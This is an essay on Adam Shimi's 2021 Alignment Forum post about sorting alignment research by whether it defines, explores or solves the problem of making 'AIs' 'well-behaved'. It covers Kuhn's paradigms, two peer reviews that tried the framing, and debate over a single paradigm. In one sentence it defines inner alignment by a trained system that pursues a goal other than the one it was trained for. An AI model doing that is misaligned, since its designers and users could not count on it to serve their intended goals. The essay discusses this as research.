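# Adam Shimi's "Epistemological Framing for AI Alignment Research"

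## What the post responded to, and what Kuhn meant by a paradigm

Adam Shimi published the short post "Epistemological Framing for AI Alignment Research" on March 8, 2021, on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what we want. Shimi sorts alignment research by the kind of progress it makes, and he argues that the field should work with several paradigms instead of settling on one. The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Roughly, it means the assumptions that researchers in a field share about which theories to work from, which problems are worth their time and what would count as a solution.

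When he wrote the post, Shimi was an independent researcher and fairly new to alignment. He had finished a PhD in 2020 on the theory of distributed computing, the study of how separate computers can work together on a task. Since mid-2020 he had been working with Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment. These details come from the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, which lists $60,000 for Shimi to do a year of independent alignment research, with a payout date of April 2, less than four weeks after the post. Adam Gleave, who wrote up the grant, particularly liked a literature review in which Shimi had sorted out people's different reasons for studying goal-directedness (what it means for a system to pursue goals). Gleave called this kind of work "research distillation" and thought the field would benefit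 from more of it. Digesting other people's papers during his first year in the field gave Shimi good reason to care how they fit together.

Gleave also mentioned that Shimi wanted a job at an organisation and had found it hard to get one during the pandemic. In April 2022, Conjecture (2022), a new for-profit alignment company in London, announced its launch and named him among its early staff.

### Placing a paper by its type

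Shimi begins with a reader who opens the Forum, finds a new post and wonders how it fits with the rest of the field. He admits that his own best guess came from the author's name and a few keywords, which usually pointed to a school, such as the work of the researcher Paul Christiano or MIRI's work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Shimi thought this was a weak way to understand new research, because the reader learns who the author's allies are but little about what the author has contributed.

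He contrasts this with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or other resources a computational problem requires. There, he says, a reader doesn't really need to know who wrote a paper, because the paper usually contains one of a few familiar types of result:

- A lower bound is a proof that no method can solve a problem with less than a certain amount of some resource. For example, any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing them two at a time needs, in the worst case, on the order of n log n comparisons.
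- A completeness result shows that a problem belongs to a certain class of problems and is among the hardest in it, because every other problem in the class can be turned into it.
- An algorithm is a procedure that solves the problem, usually with a proof of how much time or memory it takes.

Complexity theorists define classes of problems by the resources they require, and try to prove that the classes differ. Each type of result has a known role in this work. An algorithm can show that a problem belongs to a class, and a lower bound can show that it doesn't. Completeness connects a single problem to a whole class. For example, a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. So a trained reader can judge roughly how important a theorem is without knowing who proved it, and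 researchers can rely on the same training when they explain why their results matter.

Shimi's explanation for the difference is that complexity theory has a paradigm and alignment doesn't.

### Kuhn's paradigms

Kuhn took his doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1949, then moved into the history of science and later into philosophy. He set out his account of scientific change in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Its second chapter, "The Route to Normal Science", starts from past achievements that a scientific community accepts, for a time, as the foundation of its work. Kuhn calls such an achievement a paradigm if it is impressive enough to win a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's chemistry did both.

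Normal science is the research that people do once they share a paradigm, and Kuhn describes it as puzzle-solving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, normal scientists are like people doing a crossword in that they expect to have a reasonable chance of finishing and expect success to depend mostly on their own ability. They don't spend their time testing the theory that guides them. When a result doesn't fit, they ignore it or explain it away if they can. They lose confidence in the theory only when especially troublesome results pile up. A rival paradigm may then replace the old one, which Kuhn calls a scientific revolution.

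Céline Henne, in *Framed and framing inquiry*, makes a similar distinction between working within a set of concepts and building one. Biochemists who study how temperature affects protein synthesis take both the concept of temperature and their thermometers for granted. The physicist William Thomson couldn't do that when building a theory around absolute temperature. Before a field has a paradigm, many of its researchers are in a position similar to Thomson's.

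Kuhn's main example of that earlier condition is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when nearly every important experimenter had his own view of what electricity was. They all did electrical experiments and mostly read each other's work, yet they disagreed about which effects were basic. Some started from attraction and the electricity that rubbing produces. They treated repulsion as a mechanical bounce and put off dealing with conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Others considered repulsion as basic as attraction, but they too could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but they had trouble explaining a number of attractions and repulsions that their rivals considered central.

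The fluid theory turned out to be the fruitful one. If electricity is a fluid, it makes sense to try to bottle it, and several people did. The result was the Leyden jar, a device for storing electric charge, which at least two investigators developed independently in the early 1740s. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring nature at random would have come up with it. Benjamin Franklin then worked out a theory that explained the jar, and this explanation was the most effective argument for his theory. It became the paradigm even though it couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn says that a theory has to look better than its competitors to become a paradigm, and that no paradigm ever explains all the facts.

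After that, electricians could stop arguing about first principles in every book. They built special equipment to study certain effects in much more detail than before. Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, did not accept Franklin's theory, and he lived to see himself almost the last member of his school. At least in this case, a shared paradigm left room for quite a basic disagreement among those who accepted it. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one, and the argument went on for years. But both sides soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, and they got on with their research.

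*Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), an article in *Endeavour*, notes that historians' understanding of the period has changed significantly since Kuhn made it a leading example. Kuhn's account is still a good guide to what he had in mind, whether or not it is accurate history.

Kuhn sometimes calls the time before a field's first paradigm its "pre-paradigm" period, and alignment researchers usually say "pre-paradigmatic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rival schools in this period put so much energy into arguing over fundamentals that even a single school finds it hard to make progress. Kuhn saw this in the study of light before Newton, when each author felt he had to rebuild the subject from the ground up and wrote as much for the members of other schools as about nature. Shimi's reader faces a similar situation on the Forum. If each author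 starts from different foundations, knowing the author's school is a shortcut to understanding the work, though a poor one.

Kuhn insists that these early researchers were scientists, and that Newton drew on concepts and techniques from all the rival schools of optics. A field without a paradigm can still make discoveries, but they don't easily accumulate.

### What Shimi took from Kuhn

Kuhn used "paradigm" so loosely that Margaret Masterman complained about it in print in 1970, and he clarified the term that year in a postscript to his second edition. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is one exemplary piece of work that other researchers copy. They use it to find new puzzles and ways to approach them, and they judge later solutions against it. In the broad sense, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paradigm is the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides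 a scientist's daily work. Kuhn later renamed this the "disciplinary matrix".

Shimi uses the broad sense, describing paradigms as shared assumptions about theories, interesting problems and how to evaluate solutions. He doesn't mention the exemplary achievement. I think this omission matters in a field whose researchers are wondering how to get a paradigm. They can agree on assumptions by talking to each other, but an exemplary achievement requires somebody to solve a problem so well that others want to imitate the solution.

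Kuhn was also describing how sciences have developed, not giving instructions for founding one. Franklin's theory won because it explained the Leyden jar, not because electricians collectively decided to adopt it. Kuhn writes that history suggests the road to a firm consensus is "extraordinarily arduous". In his 1970 essay *Consolations for the Specialist*, Paul Feyerabend, who had been Kuhn's colleague at Berkeley, complained about social scientists who thought they had found a recipe in Kuhn's book: restricting criticism, cutting the number of comprehensive theories down to one and stopping students from speculating along other lines. Feyerabend asked whether this was what Kuhn wanted. He quoted a social scientist who in 1967 had placed his own field in what Kuhn might call a "pre-paradigm" stage, so alignment researchers were not the first to describe themselves this way.

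It's also unclear how much of Kuhn's pattern should apply to alignment. His book is about the natural sciences, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not see the same pattern in the social sciences or the humanities. He links a field's first paradigm to the founding of its specialist journals and societies, but makes an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to serve an outside need. Alignment researchers are also trying to meet an outside need.

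The comparison with complexity theory may be too generous to alignment research. Kuhn exempts mathematics from his account of early disorder because its first firm paradigms date from prehistory, and he also exempts fields that grew out of mature specialties. Complexity theorists inherited mathematical proof, and with it a settled way to tell whether a result is right, but alignment researchers had no single inheritance of that kind.

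### "Pre-paradigmatic" in alignment by 2021

The comments under Shimi's post show that Kuhn's vocabulary was already common among alignment researchers. One commenter had heard lots of people say that alignment is "preparadigmatic, and that makes it confusing and hard to navigate", but knew of nobody who was pushing to get the field a paradigm soon. Shimi told another reader that he had encountered that push in calls and chats, not really in published posts, and didn't want to name people for what they had said in private. Rohin Shah, in a summary for his *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote that researchers were not yet "sufficiently deconfused" to commit to a specific paradigm.

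Gleave made a related complaint without using Kuhn's term "paradigm". In the Long-Term Future Fund report, he wrote that "slippery and imprecise language is common in AI safety" and often leads to confusion. He doubted that anyone would find a definition of goal-directedness that everybody accepted, but he expected the attempts to reveal hidden assumptions.

Shimi agreed that alignment needs paradigms, but he wanted several, within a larger structure that separates defining the terms of the problem, exploring those definitions, and solving the problem as defined. He argued that a single paradigm for the whole field would either draw effort away from solutions or fix the definition of the problem too early. In March 2021 he asked what kinds of progress alignment researchers can make, but he did not address what evidence should convince them that they have made progress.

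## How the framing sorts alignment research, and how it fared in two reviews

Shimi states the alignment problem as "Make AIs well-behaved" and deliberately leaves "AIs" and "well-behaved" vague. "AIs" stands for the AI-related systems we will end up building, and "well-behaved" for what we actually want them to do. Researchers can make progress by defining these terms, exploring the definitions or solving the resulting problem.

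Shimi expects readers to ask why a problem needs exploring once it has been defined, since all that seems to remain is solving it. He replies that this would hold only if people were logically omniscient, meaning they automatically knew everything that follows from what they already know. For example, a child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and those rules determine which openings are sound, but players have needed centuries to find out which ones are.

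HCH, a definition that Shimi uses several times, is a similar example from alignment. Paul Christiano proposed it as a way to pin down a person's considered judgement, and the letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question and can pass smaller questions to assistants. Each assistant is a copy of the same person, with assistants of their own, and so on without end. HCH's answer is whatever the person at the top says. The definition is short, but it takes exploring to work out whether such a tree of people could do advanced physics, or whether one bad answer near the bottom would spoil everything above it.

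### Two terms and three activities

Researchers can define or explore either of the two terms:

| | "AIs" | "Well-behaved" |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining** | Work out which systems we will probably build. Example: Daniel Kokotajlo's posts on timelines (forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive) | Work out what we want from those systems, such as following a person's considered judgement |
| **Exploring** | Assume a kind of system, most probably deep learning, and study the aspects of it that matter for alignment | Assume a property and work out what it involves. Examples: posts on HCH, research on embedded agency |

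Shimi compares research on "AIs" to natural science because it studies physical events, namely people building AI systems and what those systems do. Research on "well-behaved" reminds him more of theoretical computer science, where people study an abstract idea formally or semi-formally.

Solving doesn't fit in either column because it needs an answer from both. It includes proposals for aligning AI, criticisms of those proposals and proofs that some approach can't work. Shimi argues that anyone working on a solution already assumes at least a partial answer about both terms, and that readers would understand the work better if its author stated those assumptions. He doesn't want researchers to wait for perfect definitions before trying to solve anything.

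### Three examples of solving

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is Christiano's proposal for training an AI that approximates HCH. It starts with a model that answers easy questions roughly as a certain person would. In the amplification step, that person gets several copies of the model as assistants and can answer harder questions by splitting them up, handing out the pieces and combining the answers. The distillation step trains a new model to give the same answers without assistants, and this model becomes the assistant in the next round. If nothing goes wrong, each round adds roughly one more layer of the HCH tree.

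According to Shimi, IDA assumes that "AIs" means deep learning models for answering questions and that "well-behaved" means following HCH. Stating these assumptions separates objections that are easy to confuse. A critic could object that companies might build AIs that act in the world instead of answering questions, or that HCH might give answers nobody should want. Neither objection would show that IDA fails at the task Christiano set for it. The critic would have to argue that the training won't reproduce HCH.

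Shimi's next example is an impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes a person's behaviour and tries to infer what they want. Suppose a man eats cake every evening. He may want cake and be good at getting it, or he may want to lose weight and be bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which captures what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour π and looks for a pair such that p(R) = π. Behaviour alone can't rule out any R, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless.

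Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit. One combines a perfectly rational planner with a desire to do exactly what the person in fact does. Another combines a planner that always does the worst possible thing with the opposite desire.

Shimi classifies this as solving. He takes "AIs" to mean systems trained by deep reinforcement learning (neural networks that learn from rewards) and "well-behaved" to mean consistent with observed human behaviour. The definition of "AIs" is rather loose, because the proof doesn't depend on neural networks and applies to any system that tries to infer what people want from their behaviour without further assumptions.

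The framing also doesn't help decide how much the result matters. Readers disagreed about that in the comments on Shimi's *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), a request for Alignment Forum posts worth reviewing carefully. Kokotajlo suggested a post of his own in which he argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument was bad, although many people cited it with approval. Gordon Seidoh Worley thought people still underrated the general lesson, because he kept seeing papers that overlooked it.

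The last example is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced it in 2016. They imagine traders who bet on the statements at prices equal to the algorithm's probabilities. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose it kept assigning 50% to statements of a kind that a trader could quickly recognise as true. The trader could buy each bet for 50 cents, collect a dollar when the proof arrived, and repeat this forever, so a logical inductor has to learn the pattern and raise its prices.

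Here "AIs" means embedded agents, and "well-behaved" means handling logical uncertainty reasonably. An embedded agent is smaller than the world it reasons about, so it can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs and has to guess. But Shimi also lists being a good embedded agent as a possible part of "well-behaved", so the same idea appears under both terms. It's also a stretch to count abstract agents as the systems we will end up building.

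### Work that doesn't fit neatly

Shimi concedes that a single paper can belong to more than one category. His example is the paper on logical induction, which sets out a criterion for part of "well-behaved" and then gives an algorithm to show that something can satisfy it. Shimi doesn't mention it, but much of the paper also proves what follows from the criterion, which looks like exploring. He thinks the contributions are usually easy to separate, and that separating them greatly helps people who are learning the field.

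The two terms also depend on each other. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it for, rather than another goal that happened to produce good results in training. Inner alignment makes sense as part of "well-behaved" only if "AIs" are models produced by a training process that improves them in small steps. Shimi doesn't think this dependence is a real problem for the framing.

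Some work doesn't fall into any category. Shimi's main example is John Wentworth's research on abstraction, which studies how to discard most of a system's detail and keep what matters from a distance. For instance, to predict how a gas will push on a piston, you need its temperature but not the position of every molecule. Shimi calls this research a more fundamental building block that affects several categories. He suggests that naming those categories could still help readers see why the research is relevant.

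Rohin Shah had arrived at a similar idea, which he calls threat models, but Shimi learned about it only when Shah emailed him. A threat model combines a development model, which describes what AI will look like, with a risk model, which describes how it will fail. Shah complained that some earlier work had only one of the two. Shimi similarly requires work on solutions to have accounts of both "AIs" and "well-behaved".

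The main difference is that Shah starts from what goes wrong and Shimi from what we want, which can change how we judge a piece of work. Logical inductors easily meet Shimi's requirement, because reasoning well under logical uncertainty is a desirable property. It's harder to say which disaster would follow from reasoning badly, and Shah's version would push a researcher to do so.

### Trying the framing on other people's posts

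Shimi admitted that one post couldn't show that the whole field should adopt his framing. He hoped to "falsify" its usefulness by applying it in a series of reviews he was writing with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret.

The three had started the project for other reasons. When Shimi asked for suggestions on February 16, 2021, three weeks before he published the framing, he wanted to learn how to review technical posts well and eventually to draft guidelines for an official review process on the Forum. Feedback on the Forum was patchy, and *An alignment journal*, a plan for a peer-reviewed publication, also describes feedback on informal research as "extremely uneven and illegible".

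Shimi did try to make the test fair. He said his co-reviewers were less invested in the framing than he was and could be quite critical, and that they had chosen some posts for not fitting it neatly.

#### Kokotajlo on computing power

The first post they reviewed was a poor test of the framing, because Kokotajlo had suggested it himself and Shimi had already used Kokotajlo's posts on timelines as his example of defining "AIs".

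In "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", Kokotajlo asks what people could do with current AI methods if they had a trillion times as much computing power (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs). In one of his five scenarios, they train a giant version of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, on every game in an online store's library and on language tasks. In another, they simulate evolution. He argues that these would probably be enough for transformative AI, which would change the world on a huge scale, and that people who agree should expect it sooner than a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra suggests.

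Shimi wrote *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (2021) on behalf of himself, Collman and Perret. He says the post "fits perfectly" in the category about "AIs". He reads it as an argument that scaled-up versions of current AI are the kind we should worry about, and he thinks it contributes nothing to the other categories. Collman and Perret, however, didn't find it intuitive that an argument about when we will build AI belongs with research on what kind we will build. They also thought the post looked more like a warning to people who expect AI to need better algorithms first.

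Shimi's reading is defensible, because AI that arrives soon will probably use existing methods. But in the comments under *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Kokotajlo explains his post in terms of timing, which supports those who doubt Shimi's reading.

The reviewers' more serious objection was that the post's relevance depended mostly on whether people could plausibly get a trillion times more computing power in a short time. Kokotajlo answered that he didn't assume this or even believe it. Cotra's forecast gives a 50% chance that 12 more orders of magnitude would be enough with the knowledge of 2020. Raising that to 80% while keeping the shape of her distribution also raises the chance that six would be enough, which the world might reach much sooner. He calculated that the median forecast would then fall in the late 2030s.

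One reviewer admitted misreading a key sentence but still saw no reason to change the odds for six orders of magnitude. The reviewer argued that showing a trillion dollars would pay for a project shouldn't make you more confident that a million would. Kokotajlo replied that when you rule out the most expensive possibilities, you should spread their probability over all the others.

A commenter replied with an example in which you toss two coins. You score 1 if the first lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 if the second lands heads and 3 if the second lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you then learn that the second coin landed heads, you can rule out a 3. Dividing its 25% between 1 and 2 in proportion to their original chances would raise the chance of a 1 to two-thirds, but the correct figure is still one-half, because the second coin has no bearing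 on the first. Similarly, good evidence about 12 orders of magnitude might have little bearing on six. Kokotajlo accepted that the evidence needn't affect every possibility equally, but maintained that his conclusion would hold for most readers.

This argument was useful, but the framing played no part in it. Shimi had correctly categorized the post as being about "AIs" while he and his colleagues misunderstood one of its central premises, so categorizing a post correctly doesn't show that you have followed its reasoning.

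#### Demski on norms

The second review, which Perret again wrote for all three, came out on June 6, 2021, and covered Abram Demski's "Learning Normativity: A Research Agenda". Demski wants AI systems to learn norms the way people learn a language. Nobody knows all the rules of English, and the rules people can state don't quite fit how they speak, yet learners manage. An AI would have to learn similarly, without any perfectly reliable feedback. It would need feedback on how to interpret feedback, then feedback on that, and Demski looks for ways to handle all these levels at once.

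The reviewers placed the post "squarely" in the "well-behaved" category because Demski proposes new requirements for aligned systems. They thought its last section might count as solving. There Demski tests his requirements on a design that uses quantilizers, systems that pick at random from the better options instead of always taking the best one. He concludes that the design falls short.

This time the framing's categories separated the section on quantilizers from the rest of the post, which matched a split the reviewers wanted. They thought the section was too technical for the rest and would have worked better as a separate post. But they had reached that view earlier in the review, by considering the tone and the likely audience. Their other main criticisms didn't come from the framing either. They doubted that language has a single correct usage for a learner to approach, and they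 wanted Demski to argue that his requirements were critical for safety and not merely "nice to have".

### What the reviews could show

The reviewers used a slightly different framing from the March post. Shimi's three categories in that post are the activities of defining, exploring and solving, while the reviews use the subjects "AIs", "well-behaved" and solving. So when Perret puts Demski's post in "the second category", he means research on "well-behaved", but a reader who knows the March post might think he means exploring. Shimi had begun to make this switch himself in the March post, which ends with a summary listing the three subjects.

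As a result, the reviews never tested the distinction between defining and exploring. Demski's post would have been a good test case. He proposes requirements, which is defining, but he also works out where they lead, including to endless levels of feedback, and that looks more like exploring.

It's also unclear what result would have counted against the framing. Shimi had already allowed for work that spans categories and work that fits none, so a bad fit wouldn't have refuted it. He was claiming that the framing is useful, and Kokotajlo had warned him in a comment on the March post that this would be hard to test because it depended on Shimi's own judgement. The reviewers didn't compare their reviews with ones written without the framing, or ask newcomers whether it helped them understand the field.

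A better test would be to ask several people to sort the same posts independently and count how often they agree. The first review was a tiny version of this, with three people and one post, and they didn't agree.

The project seems to have stopped after two reviews, without publishing guidelines or a verdict on the framing. On the project's page, *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret say only that they want a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like.

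Others took up the question when LessWrong, the discussion site whose team runs the Alignment Forum, held its annual review of posts from 2021. The post *Review AI Alignment posts* encouraged researchers to take part, while noting that shared standards are hard to create in a field that is still "quite preparadigmatic". Shah usually found a close look at the details useful, but he expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a piece of work was worth doing at all instead. He also doubted that they would catch mistakes the authors had missed.

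## The argument against adopting a single paradigm, and the objections to it

The two reviews tried out Shimi's categories but did not discuss the other half of his post, where he argues against giving alignment a single paradigm. He saw only two straightforward ways to create one. An abstraction paradigm would build the field around one fundamental notion, such as agency, in the hope that alignment would be easy once researchers fully understood it. A problem paradigm would set one definition of "AIs" and one of "well-behaved", and everyone would work on the resulting problem.

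### The abstraction paradigm

Shimi's model here is computability, the study of which problems a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed list of rules. As Shimi states it, the Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system can compute. The thesis lets researchers study a precise object instead of a vague idea. For example, Turing proved that no Turing machine can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will stop or run forever. If the thesis is true, no other kind of computer can do it either, so nobody needs to look for one.

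Several people had told Shimi that agency could play this role in alignment. He concedes a lot to them. He thinks the work is valuable, and for the sake of argument he allows that a complete understanding of agency would basically solve the problem. His case against relying on it alone has four premises:

1. Alignment is a problem that people want to solve, whereas a paradigm normally explains a phenomenon, such as electricity, or an abstraction, such as computation.
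2. A field's first paradigm usually can't handle the questions that later paradigms treat as fundamental.
3. Getting from the first paradigm to the later ones takes decades at best and centuries at worst.
4. Advanced AI may arrive sooner than that.

Shimi would still keep research on agency, as part of the work of defining "well-behaved", while other people tried to solve alignment using the best current account of agency. Each group would learn from the other.

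The difference between a problem and a phenomenon doesn't prove much by itself, because science, as Shimi admits, has often produced tools that make hard problems easy. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that alignment is a problem with a solution. It compares alignment to geopolitical stability or a happy marriage, which people have to keep working at. A commenter replied that a system generally good at managing such things would be a solution. Shimi's premise holds either way, since managing something is also a practical task.

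Shimi appeals to "historical examples" for his claim about first paradigms but doesn't describe any. Computability fits the claim fairly well. In Turing's theory, a problem counts as computable even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. The question of how long a problem takes became central only with complexity theory in the 1960s, about thirty years later. Complexity theorists studied it by counting the steps of a Turing machine, so the first paradigm had made the later question precise enough to study. Someone who wants to start with agency could accept all of this history except the thirty-year delay.

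So the argument depends mostly on time. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay it. Thirty years would be far too long on that schedule. AI systems might speed up the research, which would make the historical pace a poor guide, but people would still have to judge whether the results were good.

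Short timelines also count against dividing researchers among many approaches. If a theory of agency needs a few dozen people working together for five years, splitting them among six approaches could mean that none succeeds. Shimi's advice is good if each approach has a decent chance of succeeding with a small team, but he doesn't try to show that this is so.

### The problem paradigm

Suppose alignment researchers had agreed in 2021 that "AIs" meant models that answer questions and "well-behaved" meant following HCH, Christiano's imaginary tree of people consulting copies of themselves. They could have compared their solutions easily, but anyone arguing that companies would soon build AIs that act in the world would have been off topic, even if they were right.

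Shimi argues against adopting a single paradigm because researchers know too little to choose its definitions, especially of "well-behaved", and because they stop valuing work on the definitions once they have chosen them. They can then make progress without knowing what goal they are progressing towards.

The case for waiting has weakened for "AIs". Shimi guessed in 2021 that most people would assume deep learning, and they still do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory of how these networks learn, which it calls learning mechanics, is emerging. Such a theory would give research on "AIs" something like the natural-science paradigm Shimi had in mind for it.

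There is no similar agreement about what "well-behaved" means. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the current paradigm as one of preventing harm and argues that researchers should also make human flourishing a technical target. This would add to safety work rather than replace it. A system could easily pass every test for harm and still do nothing for anyone's flourishing.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives a good reason to worry about what a definition would exclude. It considers a simple definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Many researchers would probably agree with this, but people often treat some research that fits the definition as marginal, or as not safety research at all. Where they draw the boundary affects which projects get priority and whose concerns institutions hear.

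Shimi's other complaint is less convincing. Researchers can adopt a definition provisionally and drop it when it causes problems, and sometimes they can't find the problems until they've adopted it. Armstrong and Mindermann, for example, had to take seriously the idea of inferring what people want from their behaviour before they could prove that behaviour alone isn't enough. Shimi accepts this for individual projects and objects only to making everyone assume the same definitions.

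### Other ways to have one paradigm

Shimi's claim that there are "only two straightforward ways" is an impression he doesn't prove. Kuhn's narrower meaning of "paradigm" suggests a third way. Somebody could solve one alignment problem so impressively that others copied the method, without anyone settling on a fundamental notion or on definitions for the whole field.

A field could also share a way of building things. *Paradigms and theory choice in AI* extends Kuhn's idea from science to the philosophy of design, and *The space of systems and the space of maps* uses "maps" to include blueprints for building new parts of reality as well as maps for understanding it. Bridge engineers share load calculations, safety margins and test procedures, which they can use for a footbridge or a railway viaduct. Such a paradigm would focus on applications from the start and let researchers change their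 minds about the goal. Its weakness is that the whole field would rely on the same tests, and if those measured the wrong thing, researchers would get better at the wrong thing.

One commenter on Shimi's post compared alignment to engineering to argue for having several paradigms. Programmers can repeat a task with a loop, which runs the same instructions repeatedly, or with recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on a smaller version of the task. The two can do the same things but lead to very different designs. The commenter thought it would be pretty bad if everyone who used loops had to talk in terms of recursion because recursion was the dominant paradigm.

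### The comment thread

Two commenters doubted that anyone held the view Shimi was attacking, which he had encountered only in private conversations. One suspected that Shimi might have heard people complain that alignment was pre-paradigmatic and misunderstood them to mean that the field should get a paradigm as soon as possible.

This is plausible, given how loosely people use the word. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms*, a forum discussion, didn't think that people who call alignment "pre-paradigmatic" share a precise idea of what it means, and remarked that most of them don't seem to have read Kuhn. But *Disagreements about alignment* comes close to the view Shimi argues against. It takes the phrase to suggest that alignment will one day have a clear paradigm, and recommends deliberately building consensus about the foundations of different research agendas, though it doesn't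 tell researchers to pick one agenda and drop the rest.

Kokotajlo's main objection was that Shimi was himself trying to make alignment paradigmatic. Kokotajlo argued that research clumps into paradigms, that people draw the boundaries of fields partly around these clumps, and that a field can be more or less paradigmatic. Shimi wanted several paradigms and a structure to hold them together, which would make alignment more paradigmatic. Kokotajlo didn't mind this, and called the proposal "a fairly solid, safe first step". Shimi basically agreed. An earlier draft had argued outright that alignment should become paradigmatic, and in his last rewrite he had tried to hint that his framing was the right way to do it.

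Kokotajlo suggested presenting the argument as a warning against choosing a paradigm too early in a young and confused field. Shimi answered that this was only half of his argument. He also thinks that a field devoted to solving a problem, whether young or old, needs one paradigm for "AIs" and another for "well-behaved", and that researchers get a paradigm for solving the problem from those two.

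This makes his pluralism more temporary than it first appears. He separates the two terms permanently, but he wants several candidates for each only while knowledge is poor. He even expects a shared global paradigm for "well-behaved", with individual researchers championing particular properties within it. If that happened for both terms, the field would have something very like a problem paradigm, except that people could still question the definitions.

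Kokotajlo also found the post "too meta" and asked what anyone should do differently. He listed some attempts at a paradigm that everyone might follow, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the work of Christiano and MIRI, and Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) proposal. He assumed Shimi didn't want people to stop writing such things. If Shimi only meant that people shouldn't get too attached to one paradigm, Kokotajlo thought they were already pretty good about that.

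Shimi replied that the confusion came from treating these as rival paradigms. He suggested that readers split each one into its account of "AIs" and its account of "well-behaved" to see where the proposals agree and differ. He didn't work through an example, but Bostrom and Drexler make a good one. Bostrom worries mostly about a single powerful agent with its own goals, while Drexler expects many separate services that each do a limited task. They disagree about "AIs" before the question of good behavior comes up, so a safeguard designed for one kind of system may be pointless for the other. The framing is modestly useful for locating disagreements like this.

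Another commenter agreed that it's annoying to need to know an author before you can understand a post, but feared that asking everyone to explain their frame would fill posts with boilerplate. The commenter also hadn't seen enough alternative framings to know how strongly to endorse Shimi's. The boilerplate needn't be bad if authors keep it to a sentence, such as "This assumes that AIs are models that answer questions and that we want them to follow HCH." Readers probably need the explanation most when an author's assumptions take a page to explain.

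### Wentworth's bet on foundations

In December 2021, nine months after Shimi's post, John Wentworth published a plan to devote nearly all his own effort to an approach that Shimi didn't want the whole field to focus on exclusively. Wentworth, whose research on abstraction Shimi had struggled to categorize, wanted to sort out the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, even though he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in perhaps 10 to 15 years.

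Wentworth used "confusion" to mean that researchers didn't know which questions to ask, which approximations would work or what they could safely ignore. People who launch satellites know these things, but alignment researchers couldn't say whether a bacterium is an agent, or how to look inside a trained neural network and identify its goals. Until they could, Wentworth thought, repeated testing and improvement wouldn't help much, just as extending a glider's range won't get it to the moon.

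He also denied that short timelines were a reason to work on something else. He thought it would take 18 to 24 months to throw together a solution from whatever people understood by then, so he planned to change course only when about that much time was left. Until then, he expected even partial progress on foundations to be worth more than anything else he could do. For example, a better theory of abstraction might give researchers tools for examining neural networks long before anyone had a full theory of agency.

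The sharpest disagreement with Shimi is about speed. Shimi thought that getting past a first paradigm takes decades, while Wentworth expected alignment to go from basically pre-paradigmatic to basically paradigmatic in about five years. He expected at least to have a workable paradigm himself, even if others didn't adopt it. He hoped for a tool that would let people measure abstractions directly, as a thermometer measures temperature, and stop arguing about them. But he didn't ask everyone to join him, and he was glad that others were pursuing different strategies.

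Wentworth argued that his research should go faster than MIRI's earlier work on agency because MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain properties, when it should have been studying agents in general, from bacteria to markets. But Scott Garrabrant of MIRI thought MIRI had been aiming at nearly the same target, so its slow progress should worry Wentworth about as much as if MIRI had done exactly his research for half as long. Garrabrant didn't consider this a large worry, because MIRI had averaged only about four public researchers on the subject over the previous decade.

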